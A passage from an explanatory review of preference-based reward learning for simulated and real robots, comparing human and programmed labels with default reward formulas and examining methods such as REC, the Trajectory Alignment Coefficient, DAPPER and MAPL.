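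Luu and colleagues plotted learned rewards against true ones. With ten programmed labels, VOTP's rewards correlated much better with the true rewards than did the rewards from a model trained on those labels alone. This is more direct evidence of what was learned than a policy's score, but the clips again came from the recordings.

A harder test is to ask for behaviour that the recordings never show in full. Shin and colleagues used recordings of a simulated ball moving between random points in a maze and taught it to circle the maze anticlockwise, although no recording contained a complete circuit. All six participants in a small user study succeeded. Another experiment used recordings of random movements by a cart with a pole attached. In these, the pole swung anticlockwise with the cart in view for an average of 72 out of 200 steps. The trained policy kept the cart in view and the pole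 swinging anticlockwise for 190. Imitation alone could not have produced these results, so the learned reward must have guided the policy.

The six participants also taught the ball to reach a goal in a medium-sized maze. The best version of the method scored 122.6, compared with 134.6 for the true reward, 34.5 for a zero reward and 30.5 for a constant one. This is good evidence that human labels conveyed the goal, because the zero and constant rewards scored much lower. But the reward model only had to learn which place in the maze people preferred, and the recordings covered the maze well. Learning what makes a good stride is harder, and none of these studies tested whether a walking robot could learn a gait missing from its recordings.

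## Why people and the default reward rank the same clip differently

Even if a person labels every clip exactly as they intend, the trained policy can earn a poor return under the default reward, because the person and the reward may rank clips differently. Some reward formulas penalize things that aren't visible on video, and others leave out things any viewer would notice. People also disagree with each other, so no single formula could match all of them.

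### Effort that raters cannot see

HalfCheetah, Gymnasium's two-legged runner, earns reward for speed and loses some for effort. The Farama Foundation's *Half Cheetah* page gives the default weights as 1 and 0.1, so the reward at each step is

$$r = v - 0.1\,(a_1^2 + \dots + a_6^2)$$

where $v$ is the forward speed in metres per second and the $a_i$ are the six motor commands, each between −1 and 1.

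Suppose one clip shows the cheetah running at 5.0 metres per second with every motor at full power. The squared motor commands add up to 6, so the effort penalty is 0.6 and the reward is 4.4 per step. In another clip, the cheetah runs at 4.7 metres per second and the squared commands add up to 2, so the penalty is 0.2 and the reward is 4.5. A viewer who wants the cheetah to run fast will prefer the first clip, while a perfect programmed labeller will always pick the second.

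The effort penalty is at most 0.6 per step, so a rater who judges by speed alone can contradict the default reward only when the two clips' speeds differ by less than 0.6 metres per second. Over a 1000-step episode, a policy that ignores effort loses at most 600 points, or about 5% of the 12,135 that D4RL's expert earns. On Walker2D, it loses at most 6 points. Christiano and colleagues avoided the problem by removing the torque penalties before they scored their policies.

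Merk, Geles and colleagues (2025) note in *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences* that a person watching a drone on video can follow its path but can't see its energy use or how fast it is rotating about each axis, and that the person's judgement depends on the camera angle. Volunteers in *Extending Test-Time Scaling* (2025) had similar difficulty comparing simulated robots from video without precise data on the motion.

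### A gait the formula does not mention

Conversely, viewers can see faults that the reward formula doesn't measure, as with the walker in *PEBBLE* that earned the maximum score on one leg. Most viewers would rank a two-legged gait higher, but the Control Suite's walking reward has no term for the legs, so both gaits get the same score if they keep the robot upright and moving fast enough.

The researchers trained a second walker on 200 comparisons they made themselves between one-second clips, and it learned to walk on both legs. At three to five seconds per answer, that is 10 to 17 minutes of labelling. They also used 200 comparisons to teach the four-legged robot to wave a front leg, and they could choose which one, so the behaviour depended on the labels.

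This kind of disagreement need not lower the score, because the formula treats the two gaits as equal and a two-legged walker can also earn the maximum reward. It would lower the score on HalfCheetah, where the reward for speed has no cap. Someone who prefers a tidy run at 4 metres per second to a scramble at 5 will train a policy with a lower return, and may be happy with it.

The evidence for the better gait is a handful of video frames and the researchers' own labels. This shows that the default reward missed something, but not how often raters with no stake in the result would correct the same fault.

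### People who want different things

People can also disagree about the two cheetah clips even when they know exactly how much effort each one took. If $w$ is the weight on effort, the clips score $5.0 - 6w$ and $4.7 - 2w$, which are equal at $w = 0.075$. The faster clip scores higher for anyone who gives effort less weight than that. At the default weight of 0.1, the slower clip scores higher, but that weight is a choice, like Walker2D's weights, and the Farama Foundation's *mo halfcheetah* leaves it to the user.

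In *LEMUR*, Adikari, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained policies for a simulated cheetah on the preferences of two of the paper's authors. One was told to prefer fast forward running and the other to prefer calm, low-effort motion. They labelled the same clips, 200 pairs each, in under 30 minutes per person. The policy trained on the first person's labels runs in long, bounding strides, while the second person's has a low, crouched gait and covers less ground. A single default reward would have to score one of these policies lower, even though neither person made a mistake in labelling.

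The experiment shows that a few hundred labels are enough for a difference in how people rank clips to affect the robot's gait. It can't show how much two people would differ without instructions, because the instructions created the conflict.

The main experiments in *LEMUR* use programmed teachers with conflicting priorities. Training one reward model on both teachers' labels, or one policy on the average of their two learned rewards, made little progress on any of the four tasks. LEMUR instead keeps a reward model for each teacher and trains six policies that strike different balances between them. LEMUR did much better, but the scoring favors it because each teacher's result comes from whichever of the six policies suits that teacher best, while the other two methods have only one policy for both teachers.

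Training a separate policy for every user is difficult because each user gives only a few labels. In *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) propose a compromise called PREC, which sorts users into a few groups and trains one reward model and one policy per group. They tested it on four simulated walking and running tasks, each with 30 simulated users. In two of the tasks, Hopper and Walker, each user has its own weights for energy efficiency, stable posture and regular gait, and approves a clip if the weighted score is above 0.5.

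A clip might score 0.3 for efficiency, 0.6 for posture and 0.9 for regularity. A user who weights these qualities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 gives the clip 0.42 overall and rejects it, while a user who weights them 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7 gives it 0.78 and approves it.

With 50 or 100 labels per user, dividing the users into three or five groups satisfied them better than training one shared policy or 30 separate ones, including the least satisfied 30% of users. This is useful evidence about how to handle disagreement once it exists, but the researchers chose how much the users would disagree and left tests with real people to future work.

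Real crowds probably contain some of this variety, as the PrefMoE results suggested. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) suggests that crowd labels may mix several distinct preferences, which would make them hard for one reward model to fit.

### A designer who disagreed with the formula

Merk and colleagues measured how often one person and one formula agree. They trained a simulated quadrotor, a drone with four propellers, to fly powerloops, which are continuous vertical circles. There was no standard benchmark formula for this, so they wrote one, which they call the shaped reward:

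$$r = 0.5\,r_{\text{circ}} - 3\,p_{\text{plane}} - \sum_i \gamma_i\,(|c_i| + c_i^2)$$

The first term, $r_{\text{circ}}$, is the drone's speed along the target circle, up to a cap. The second, $p_{\text{plane}}$, is the drone's distance from the circle's vertical plane. Each $c_i$ is the jitter in one of the drone's four commands, and its weight $\gamma_i$ is 0.008 for rotation and 0.0001 for thrust.

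Under the default reward's weights, a drone that drifts 0.1 metres sideways out of the loop's plane loses 0.3 per step, which cancels the reward for 0.6 metres per second of speed. That drift would be hard to notice from a camera that faces the loop, because it is towards or away from the viewer.

One annotator, who had also designed the shaped reward, compared 1,064 pairs of 1.25-second clips. The annotator answered "I can't tell" for 64 pairs, which left 1,000 labels. Labelling and training together took 4 hours and 43 minutes.

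| | Annotator prefers clip 1 | Annotator prefers clip 2 | Annotator calls a tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula prefers clip 1 | 323 | 167 | 37 |
| Formula prefers clip 2 | 196 | 238 | 39 |

People and the default reward agreed on 561 pairs (323 + 238) and disagreed on 363. Excluding the 76 ties, they agreed 60.7% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. The disagreements split fairly evenly, 196 to 167, so a habit of clicking on one side explains little of the result.

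Merk and colleagues conclude that hand-written rewards miss what people value in acrobatic flight, such as smoothness, timing and the overall visual impression. Inexperience is unlikely to explain the disagreement, since the annotator knew the task as well as anyone could. However, the study covers only one person, one formula and one manoeuvre. The program also chose a third to a half of the pairs because its reward models ranked the two clips differently. Such pairs are probably harder to judge than random ones, which may have lowered the agreement figure.

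#### The 88.4% figure comes from programmed labels

In the paper's best-known result, preference training reached 88.4% of the performance of training on the shaped reward. The 1,000 labels used for that result came from a program that applies the shaped reward, so the result does not depend on the annotator's judgement.

The method, REC, uses the disagreement among several reward models as a measure of uncertainty. Instead of the Bradley-Terry formula, it uses

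$$\hat P[\tau_1 \succ \tau_2] = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_1 - \mu_2}{\sqrt{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2}}\right)$$

where $\mu$ is a clip's predicted total reward, $\sigma$ is the uncertainty about that total, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. If the totals are 2.0 and 1.0 and both uncertainties are 1, the probability that the first clip is better is 0.76. If both uncertainties are 3, it falls to 0.59. REC also pays the policy a bonus for visiting states where the reward models disagree, and restarts the worst model whenever new labels arrive.

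Merk and colleagues ran the same comparison on the Control Suite's walking task, again with 1,000 programmed labels. The results below are the best scores reached during training, averaged over three seeds, with standard deviations.

| Training | Drone powerloop | Two-legged walker |
|---|---|---|
| Directly on the formula | 432.4 ± 190.8 | 930.7 ± 12.0 |
| REC | 382.4 ± 80.8 | 815.1 ± 43.3 |
| Standard preference method | 238.9 ± 157.5 | 719.0 ± 9.3 |

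On the walker, REC reached 88% of the reference policy's score, and the runs were consistent enough to trust the gap. On the drone, the scores vary so much that the same ratio means little. The reference policy's standard deviation is 190.8, nearly four times the difference of 50 between its average and REC's. Adding parts of REC one at a time gave averages of 281.0, 153.9 and 382.4, in that order. With three runs each, the differences between these averages may be mostly luck.

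Merk and colleagues give no shaped-reward score for the policy trained on the annotator's labels. The annotator chose which version of that policy to keep, and that version flew powerloops in simulation and on a real 220-gram drone. Every other policy they tried on the real drone also completed the loop, including one from the standard method, so completing it is not a demanding test. The same settings with new human labels also produced a vertical figure of eight, for which nobody had written a reward formula.

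The human-trained policy therefore learned the manoeuvre from labels that often contradicted the formula. Nobody knows how this policy would have scored under the formula, or whether independent viewers would have preferred it to the one trained on the formula.

### Putting agreement on a scale

A raw percentage leaves open what to do with ties and does not show how far the agreement is from chance. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, propose a measure called the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, based on Kendall's tau-b, a standard statistic for comparing two rankings:

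$$\sigma_{\text{TAC}} = \frac{P - Q}{\sqrt{(P + Q + X_0)(P + Q + Y_0)}}$$

$P$ is the number of pairs ordered the same way by the person and the reward, and $Q$ is the number ordered oppositely. $X_0$ is the number of pairs tied only under the reward, and $Y_0$ is the number tied only in the person's judgment. The coefficient is 1 for complete agreement, −1 for complete disagreement, and about 0 when the two rankings are unrelated.

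In the drone study $P$ is 561, $Q$ is 363, $X_0$ is 0 and $Y_0$ is 76, so

$$\sigma_{\text{TAC}} = \frac{561 - 363}{\sqrt{924 \times 1000}} = \frac{198}{961} \approx 0.21$$

Without ties, the coefficient is twice the agreement rate minus 1. An agreement rate of 60.7% therefore gives a coefficient of about 0.21, which is about a fifth of the way from chance to perfect agreement.

The coefficient can reveal faults in a reward formula before anyone trains a policy on it. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that earns 10 for a safe trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A trip with a one-in-ten chance of crashing has an expected return of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, so the formula ranks this risky trip above staying parked. A person who would rather leave the car parked, but otherwise ranks the four options as the formula does, orders five of the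 six pairs the same way. The coefficient is therefore (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67, and the one disagreement shows that the penalty for crashing is too small for that person.

The calculation needs only the person's preferences and the reward being checked, not a "true" reward. Its result is also unaffected by one harmless kind of reward shaping, in which the designer adds $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for every step from state $s$ to state $s'$. $\Phi$ can be any score for how promising a state is. Over an endless trajectory, the discounted additions cancel except for $-\Phi(s_0)$, where $s_0$ is the starting state. The returns of trajectories that start in the same state therefore all change by the same amount, so their ranking stays the same.

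Short clips from the middle of an episode usually start in different states, so reward shaping can change how they rank. A reward that gives credit early for progress might rank two 1.25-second clips differently than a person would, but rank whole flights the same way. The 0.21 from the drone study therefore applies only to short clips, and the formula's ranking of complete powerloops could be closer to the annotator's.

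### Lunar Lander, Reacher and Hopper

In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) tested whether the coefficient helps people write better rewards. They used Lunar Lander, in which a simulated spacecraft must land on a target pad. Its default reward adds up eight quantities with very different weights. An expert, who was one of the paper's authors, had compared 148 pairs of clips. Eleven people who use reinforcement learning in their work or research tried to set the weights to match the expert's preferences.

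All 11 participants saw 15 of these pairs and the return their current weights gave each clip. Six of them also saw the coefficient after every change. Policies trained on their final rewards landed on the pad 63% of the time on average, compared with 20% for the other five. The difference is statistically significant, but the groups were very small and the standard errors were 18 and 20 percentage points. The work was slow for both groups, with participants adjusting their weights 44 times on average with the coefficient and 50 times without it.

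The researchers then had a program learn the weights from the 148 labels. The usual cross-entropy loss gave a landing rate of 50%. A new loss called Soft-TAC, which approximates the coefficient, gave 70%, though the difference was not significant. For one pair of clips, the Soft-TAC loss is

$$1 - y \tanh\big(\alpha\,(G_1 - G_2)\big)$$

where $G_1$ and $G_2$ are the predicted returns, $y$ is 1 if the person prefers clip 1 and −1 otherwise, and $\alpha$ sets how sharply the loss responds to the difference. If a label contradicts the reward model by a margin of 10, cross-entropy keeps pushing hard to correct the model. With $\alpha = 1$, the Soft-TAC loss is already close to its maximum of 2 and hardly pushes at all. Training effectively gives up on labels it cannot fit, whether the rater made a mistake or noticed something the reward model has no way to represent.

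Policies trained on the default reward landed on the pad every time. The learned reward was also a weighted sum of features, so its form probably doesn't explain the shortfall. The labels, their number or the fitting method are more likely causes.

The gap was much larger on Reacher and Hopper. Six or seven people had rated clips for an earlier dataset, and Muslimani and colleagues turned the ratings into pairs, on average 9,900 per person for Reacher and 5,700 for Hopper. They trained a separate reward model on each person's preferences and a new policy on each reward model. They report the results as averages with standard errors.

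| Reward used in training | Reacher return | Hopper return |
|---|---|---|
| Default reward | −3.46 ± 0.03 | 2540 ± 214 |
| Human preferences, Soft-TAC | −23.26 ± 4.41 | 1011 ± 41 |
| Human preferences, cross-entropy | −30.58 ± 5.92 | 991 ± 56 |

The Hopper policies reached about 40% of the reference policy's return. Even that may overstate their performance. They may have hopped for a while and then fallen, but a Hopper that stood still for a full episode would collect about 1000 from the default reward's healthy bonus, roughly what these policies earned.

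These numbers are very different from the 2017 result, in which training on 700 human labels nearly matched training on the true reward for the same two robots. One likely reason is that Christiano and colleagues kept collecting labels as the policy improved, while these reward models learned only from a fixed set of ratings. The raters may also have valued something other than the default reward. To separate the two causes, the researchers would need to relabel the same pairs with a program and repeat the training.

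*Goodhart in the Planner* (2026) compares human labels with programmed ones on a task with a robot arm and a drawer. Instead of a trained policy, it uses a planner, which searches for actions that the learned reward scores highly. With the same 300 pairs, human labels gave somewhat worse results under the true reward than programmed ones, but the margins of error overlapped. Both did badly, since programmed labels began to help the planner only at around 1,200 pairs. At least on that task, having too few labels mattered more than who provided them.

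### Is the formula wrong, or the rater?

People and the default reward may rank the same clip differently because the reward formula fails to describe what people want. Research on how experts write rewards makes this explanation plausible. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) reports that 92% of the 24 practitioners surveyed had used trial and error to design their most recent reward.

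They then watched 30 people trained in reinforcement learning write a reward for a small grid world. The agent should be hungry for as few of its 200 steps as possible. It can eat only when it is not thirsty, and the food and water are in different corners. The reward consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

For 53% of the participants, the best policy under their reward failed at the task in at least one layout. One participant gave 0.5 points per step for being hungry but not thirsty, and 1 point for being neither. This reward works when the food and water are in neighbouring corners. When they are in opposite corners, the trip to the food takes so long that the agent earns more by staying hungry and collecting 0.5 points per step.

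Most participants (83%) had set the reward values by judging how good each situation was, without working out what an agent would do to accumulate reward. If designers often write reward formulas that don't match their intentions, it is less surprising that the designer of the drone's reward disagreed with it on almost two in five pairs.

People who design a reward by trial and error can also fit it to the algorithm they test it with. Among 22 participants who tried several rewards and ended with one that worked in the easy layouts, 15 had discarded a reward that did clearly better than their final one with at least one standard algorithm. Booth and colleagues separately ranked 5,196 rewards by how well they trained an agent. Changing only the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8 produced an almost unrelated ranking (Kendall's tau-b of 0.07). Some terms in a benchmark formula may therefore have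 been included because they once helped an algorithm learn, and a rater has no reason to care about them.

The study used one toy problem and gave each participant an hour. Benchmark designers have more time and can watch what their rewards produce, so their formulas are probably better than the participants', but the designers still missed the one-legged walk.

The other explanation is that the formula ranks the clips correctly and the annotator made a mistake, because of carelessness, a bad camera angle or a clip that was too short. Merk and colleagues reject this explanation for their annotator, but their data cannot rule it out, because only one person labelled the pairs and they do not report checking whether that person would give the same answers twice.

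Showing the annotator some of the pairs again would help separate random mistakes from consistent disagreement with the formula. Suppose the annotator wanted exactly what the formula rewards but made mistakes on 39.3% of the pairs. If mistakes were equally likely on every pair, the first and second answers would match only 52% of the time ($0.607^2 + 0.393^2$). If the mistakes all came from guessing on hard pairs, the answers would match 61% of the time. The rate could be higher only if the annotator got some pairs wrong more than half the time. An annotator who repeated 85% of their answers would therefore have to be applying a stable standard that differs from the formula, or be misled by the video in the same way each time.

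Researchers could tell these explanations apart by showing the annotator the same clips from another angle, or with a meter for effort and sideways drift. If the annotator's answers then agreed more with the formula, the original video had not shown something the annotator cared about. If the answers stayed the same, the annotator did not value what the formula measures. Merk and colleagues suggest both kinds of display for future studies.

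A second rater would also help explain why a person and the default reward disagree. If both raters ranked the clips the same way and the reward ranked them differently, as may have happened with the crowd on the standing task, carelessness would be an unlikely cause. But both raters could still be missing the same information, since people can't see torque.

How much return a policy loses by following the annotator also depends on the size of each disagreement. The policy can lose very little if the annotator and the formula differ mostly on pairs that the formula scores as nearly equal, but it will lose a lot if they differ on pairs with a large gap in score. Merk and colleagues report only which clip the formula scored higher, not by how much, so the loss at 60.7% agreement could be small or large.

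The clearest way to test the default reward against the clip labels is to measure an outcome that depends on neither. On Lunar Lander, the expert's main priority was landing on the pad, and policies trained on the default reward did this more reliably than policies trained on a reward learned from the expert's labels. A low agreement score between the default reward and those labels would therefore not have been a good reason to discard the default reward.

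In the racing simulator Gran Turismo 7, the default reward gave too little weight to progress along the track for the goal of driving fast. Muslimani, Du and colleagues labelled 1,429 pairs of drives by lap time and used the labels to learn that single weight. Soft-TAC raised it from the default of 1.0 to 7.0, and the average lap fell from 276.0 to 270.7 seconds. Although the labels correctly identified the faster drive in each pair, fitting them with cross-entropy, the standard training method, lowered the weight to 0.5 and slowed the average lap to 277.7 seconds, slightly worse than with the default.

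## Legged robots and humanoids trained without their engineered reward

Gymnasium's Walker2D reward has three terms, and one of them hardly affects the score. Engineers who train real walking robots use much longer formulas and tune the weight of each term by hand. Several recent systems use comparisons to replace or supplement these engineered rewards. Two of the systems train without any engineered reward, and both depend heavily on a language model.

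### What an engineered reward contains

*MAPL* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) lists the ten terms that add up to an expert's reward for the Unitree Go2, a commercial robot dog. During training, the robot receives commands for its speed and turning rate.

| Term | Weight |
|---|---|
| Matching the commanded speed | 1.0 |
| Matching the commanded turning rate | 0.5 |
| Time the feet spend in the air | 1.0 |
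| Vertical speed, squared | −2.0 |
| Rolling and pitching speed, squared | −0.05 |
| Joint torques, squared | −0.00001 |
| Joint accelerations, squared | −0.00000025 |
| Change in the action since the last step, squared | −0.01 |
| Collision of a thigh or calf | −1.0 |
| Joint beyond its limit | −10 |

The speed term is $\exp(-e^2/0.25)$, where $e$ is the difference between the commanded and actual speeds in metres per second. A robot that should walk at 1.0 metres per second but walks at 0.8 gets 0.85 out of 1, losing 0.15. A robot that walks at the right speed but bounces up and down at 0.3 metres per second loses 0.18. The slow, steady robot therefore scores slightly higher, but a person watching both could easily choose the bouncing one.

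People can't judge some of these terms from video. Joint accelerations are as hard to see as torques, and the robot's commands don't appear on screen. *ICPL* (Yu, Tan and colleagues, 2024) left a similar task out of its human trials because viewers couldn't tell whether the robot was following its commands.

Other terms reward behavior that matters only as a means to an end. The term for foot air time, for example, is probably there to discourage shuffling, and a robot with an unusual but good gait could lose points on it. A low total reward is therefore harder to interpret than a low return on Walker2D, and most studies of these robots report something narrower, such as speed error, body height or viewers' votes.

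### Preferences on top of an engineered reward

Jian, Wei and colleagues, in *LAPP*, keep the whole engineered reward. A language model, GPT-4o mini, labels the pairs of recordings, and the policy trains on the sum

$$r = \beta\, r_p + r_E$$

where $r_p$ is the learned reward and $r_E$ the engineered one. The weight $\beta$ is 1 for every task except a backflip, where it is 50 because some of the engineered terms are large.

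The added preferences change how the robot moves. At a commanded speed of 1.5 metres per second, a Go2 trained on the engineered reward alone took 2.78 steps per second. With added preferences, it took 4.54 when the prompt asked for quick steps and 1.67 when the prompt asked for slow ones. In the backflip task, the simulated robot turned through a full 360 degrees with the learned reward, but only 49 degrees on average with the engineered reward alone. Both policies first learned to jump, started some attempts in mid-air and trained with a lighter body.

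Jian and colleagues judged success by step rate, rotation and similar measurements. Their results are good evidence that preferences can add a style to a robot that already has a reward for walking, but not that preferences can teach it to walk. When Chen and colleagues removed the engineered reward $r_E$ from LAPP, it failed to learn useful policies on any of four terrains, though LAPP was not designed to work without $r_E$.

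Language-guided preference learning relies even more on an engineered reward. In *Efficiently Generating Expressive Quadruped Behaviors via Language-Guided Preference Learning*, Clark, Hejna and Sadigh (2025) first train a single policy that can trot, pace or bound at a range of speeds and body angles. Five numbers set the gait, speed and angle, and the engineered reward changes with them. A user then asks for a mood, such as "playful", and GPT-4 proposes four settings of these numbers. The user ranks the four resulting gaits, which gives six pairs, and the method uses the Bradley-Terry formula to fit the five numbers to those pairs without training the policy further.

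In simulation, a program ranked the gaits according to an expert's settings for five moods. The fitted settings had a mean squared error of 0.223, compared with 0.455 when the candidates were random and 0.821 when GPT-4 chose the settings without any ranking. Five people then described their own moods, ranked the candidates and rated the results from 1 to 7. The average rating was 5.5 for the full method, 4.0 for random candidates and 3.9 for GPT-4 alone.

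Here the users decided what counted as success, which suits a task like "playful" better than a formula would. But ranking four gaits is enough only because the policy can already produce every gait the users can choose from.

### DAPPER: the constraints teach walking and the comparisons teach posture

In the usual training loop each policy continues from the last one, so the two clips in a query often show nearly the same walk. Kadokawa, Frey and colleagues (2025), in *DAPPER*, instead train a new policy from scratch after every update of the reward model, and take the two clips from different policies. A second network, the discriminator, learns from "can't decide" answers which pairs a labeller can tell apart. It helps choose the pairs, and it also contributes to the reward:

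$$r = 0.4\,R^H + 0.6\,R^D$$

$R^H$ is the reward learned from preferences. $R^D$ is the discriminator's estimate of how easily a labeller could tell the new policy from the earlier ones.

DAPPER trains ANYmal, another four-legged robot, without the long engineered reward but keeps constraints on basic movement. The robot must move forward at 1 metre per second, give or take 0.2, without drifting sideways, turning or colliding with anything. It may break each rule on at most 10 of the 128 time steps in an episode. The comparisons only have to teach it posture and foot timing.

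A program supplied the training labels. In the main task it wanted a level body 45 centimetres above the ground, and it scored each clip by its distance from that target:

$$d = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n}} \sum_{k=1}^{n} |f_k - f_k^*|$$

Here $f_k$ is a measured feature such as body height, scaled to run from 0 to 1, $f_k^*$ is its target and $n$ is the number of features. The program picks the clip with the smaller $d$, or returns "can't decide" if the two values differ by less than a threshold. For example, a level robot that is 8 centimetres too low has a $d$ of 0.14, and one that is 16 centimetres too high has a $d$ of 0.28. The difference of 0.14 is below the smallest threshold in the main experiments, 0.2, so the program would return "can't decide".

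Kadokawa and colleagues based the thresholds on human answers. Five participants each compared 105 pairs of videos with a reference video of the target posture. They answered "can't decide" on about 60% of the most similar pairs, and on none of the pairs whose $d$ differed by more than 0.4. When they chose, they were right more than 80% of the time at every level of difficulty. This makes the program's uncertainty more realistic than that of most programmed labellers, but no policy was trained on the participants' answers.

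Training counted as successful when $d$ fell below 0.02, which for a level robot means a height within about 1.1 centimetres of the target. Kadokawa and colleagues report neither a return nor a success rate. DAPPER needed hundreds of queries, about a tenth as many as earlier methods. With the threshold at 0.4, the standard method with a single policy had not succeeded after 2000 queries. Targets with four or six features, including the timing of the feet, took more queries than the two-feature posture target.

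Participants took about seven seconds per answer, so a person would need 35 minutes to answer 300 queries. But each round of ten queries takes 13 to 14 minutes, mostly to train the new policy, so the whole process would take nearly seven hours.

The test is easier than it looks because the reward model receives the same features that the program uses to judge the clips. It only has to learn which values of height and tilt the program rates highly. A person might care about something the features don't capture, such as a heavy footfall, and the model couldn't learn that from any number of queries. Kadokawa and colleagues acknowledge that the method depends on well-chosen features, and that their six may miss smoothness, energy use or style.

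### A humanoid and a volunteer who picks videos

Yu and colleagues train policies with human feedback instead of the environment's reward. They also replace the reward model with GPT-4o, which writes reward functions as code. GPT-4o receives a description of the task and part of the simulator's code, then writes six reward functions. The researchers train a policy on each one, and a volunteer watches videos of the six policies and picks the best and the worst. GPT-4o then receives the two corresponding functions, along with a record of how their terms changed during training, and writes six new ones. After five rounds, the volunteer chooses the best video overall. Yu and colleagues count this as 49 comparisons, spread over two or three days because they have to train 30 policies.

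In one task a simulated humanoid had to run as fast as possible. A hidden score measured its forward progress, and neither GPT-4o nor the volunteer saw it. These are the scores from one volunteer's session:

| Round | Volunteer's choice | Higher score passed over |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.521 | 5.937 |
| 2 | 6.069 | none reported |
| 3 | 6.814 | none reported |
| 4 | 6.363 | 6.813 |
| 5 | 6.983 | none reported |

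In the first round, the volunteer rejected two robots that mostly spun in place and correctly saw that two others were slow. The remaining two ran in slightly different directions, and the volunteer picked the slower one because it left the frame sooner.

This volunteer seems to have wanted what the hidden score measures but misjudged the robots' speed from the video. The drone annotator in the study by Merk and colleagues, by contrast, may have had a different standard from the formula. The volunteer's mistake did little visible damage, since the robot chosen in the next round already scored higher than the one overlooked.

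The volunteers' choices may not have helped much either. The table gives the best result from five sessions of each kind, with the standard deviation across sessions.

| Who chose the best and worst | Humanoid | Ant |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteers | 8.392 ± 0.53 | 11.142 ± 0.37 |
| A program that used the hidden score | 9.227 ± 0.93 | 12.040 ± 1.69 |
| Nobody: GPT-4 wrote 30 functions without feedback | 8.306 ± 1.63 | 9.350 ± 2.35 |

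On the humanoid, the volunteers' feedback raised the best score by only 0.086. The language model's first attempts at a reward already led to higher scores than PEBBLE, which reached 6.162 with 15,000 programmed comparisons. Most of the humanoid's score therefore seems to come from what GPT-4 and GPT-4o learned about rewards before the experiment rather than from people's choices.

The comparison is probably a little unfair to the volunteers. The version without feedback appears to have used the hidden score to pick the best of its 30 policies, which would be impossible on a task without a score. But the volunteers worked with the newer GPT-4o, while the results in the other two rows came from GPT-4.

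A second task gives better evidence that the volunteer's choices mattered. Yu and colleagues asked for a humanoid that jumps "like a real human", for which there is no formula. Without guidance, the robot usually lifted one leg and pushed off with the other. In the first round, a volunteer passed over a robot that left the ground this way and chose one that tried to jump with both legs but never took off. By the last rounds, the humanoid was bending both legs and leaning forward before it jumped. Of 20 new volunteers, 17 preferred this jump to the best one produced without feedback, which a person had also selected. However, all 20 compared the same two videos, so the vote is stronger evidence about those two jumps than about how reliably the method produces good ones.

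### MAPL: no environment reward and no people

Chen and colleagues replace the ten-term reward with labels from GPT-5-mini. For each pair of clips, GPT-5-mini receives the robot's speed, height and other measurements at six moments in each clip. It compares the clips on command following, stability and smoothness, using a separate prompt for each. A reward model learns a score for each quality and adds the three using hand-set weights of 1.5 for command following, 1.0 for stability and 0.1 for smoothness. On stairs and obstacles, the smoothness weight is 0.25.

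GPT-5-mini produced more accurate labels when it was asked about each criterion separately. It agreed with the matching parts of the expert's reward on 88% of pairs for commands, 76% for stability and 98% for smoothness. When it was asked for one overall judgement, it agreed with the full reward on only 63% of pairs.

The policy doesn't train on the total score $\sigma(s_t)$ itself, but on how much the score changes from one step to the next. In an endless episode, the discounted sum of these changes is

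$$\sum_{t \ge 1} \gamma^{t-1}\big(\sigma(s_t) - \sigma(s_{t-1})\big) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t \ge 1}\gamma^{t-1}\sigma(s_t) - \sigma(s_0)$$

The right-hand side is a constant times the ordinary discounted return, minus the score of the starting state, so the same policies are best under both rewards. But adding 5 to every score no longer changes any reward, so the arbitrary level of the learned scores stops mattering. This may be one reason policies trained on the scores themselves did substantially worse.

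MAPL was trained with 500 labelled pairs per reward model and no environment reward. Across five training runs per terrain, it followed commands at least as well as the policy trained on the expert's reward on flat ground, hills, stairs and obstacles. It needed labels for all three qualities. With labels for commands alone, the robot hardly learned to move, and training on all three qualities scored nearly twice as high as training on the best two.

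The claim "equal to or better than expert-designed rewards" holds on the measure Chen and colleagues use, which combines the two reward terms for speed and turning rate and scales them by the difficulty of the terrain. The policy trained on the expert's reward also had to satisfy eight other terms, and may have given up some accuracy to reduce strain on the motors. The comparison therefore doesn't show which policy would earn more under the full reward.

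The prompts also contain much of the expertise that the method is supposed to make unnecessary. They include instructions for GPT-5-mini to weight accuracy in forward speed three times as heavily as accuracy in turning, to favour a trot when the clips are otherwise close, and to favour a body height of 0.34 metres above the ground. The expert's formula has no term for height or for a trot. MAPL's robot held its height and balance more steadily than the expert's, but only MAPL's was trained on labels that explicitly rewarded the right height.

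### Do labels from a language model say anything about people?

Jian and colleagues' prompt tells GPT-4o mini to "take the role of the humans", but the model reads exact measurements instead of watching video, because they considered current models too weak, slow and expensive at judging video. An error of 0.1 metres per second is obvious in a list of numbers but very hard to see in a clip. However, a human viewer might object to an ugly limp that none of the listed measurements captures.

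The model's standards also come largely from the prompt. In MAPL and LAPP, an engineer has already written a definition of good walking into the prompt, so the labeller resembles a programmed one whose rules are in English. Chen and colleagues' accuracy figures fit this description, since they measure agreement with the expert's formula rather than with any person.

DAPPER comes closest to a direct comparison of people and GPT-5, because both judged the same kind of posture from images. GPT-5, which received three frames from each video, was right on 62% of the standard method's queries and on 85% of DAPPER's, which are easier to tell apart. The five human participants were right more than 80% of the time even on the hardest pairs. These percentages are only roughly comparable, because the people and the model judged different sets of pairs. GPT-5 also rarely answered "can't decide", so Kadokawa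 and colleagues told it to apply a statistical test and give that answer when the test found no difference. With GPT-5's labels, DAPPER still reached the target posture within a limit of 1000 queries.

Having GPT-4 rank the gaits it had proposed worked poorly in a study by Clark and colleagues. Eleven viewers rated the results 3.90 out of 7, compared with 4.33 for gaits that GPT-4 chose without any ranking and 5.46 for those from the full method. GPT-4's rankings apparently added nothing to what was already in its proposals.

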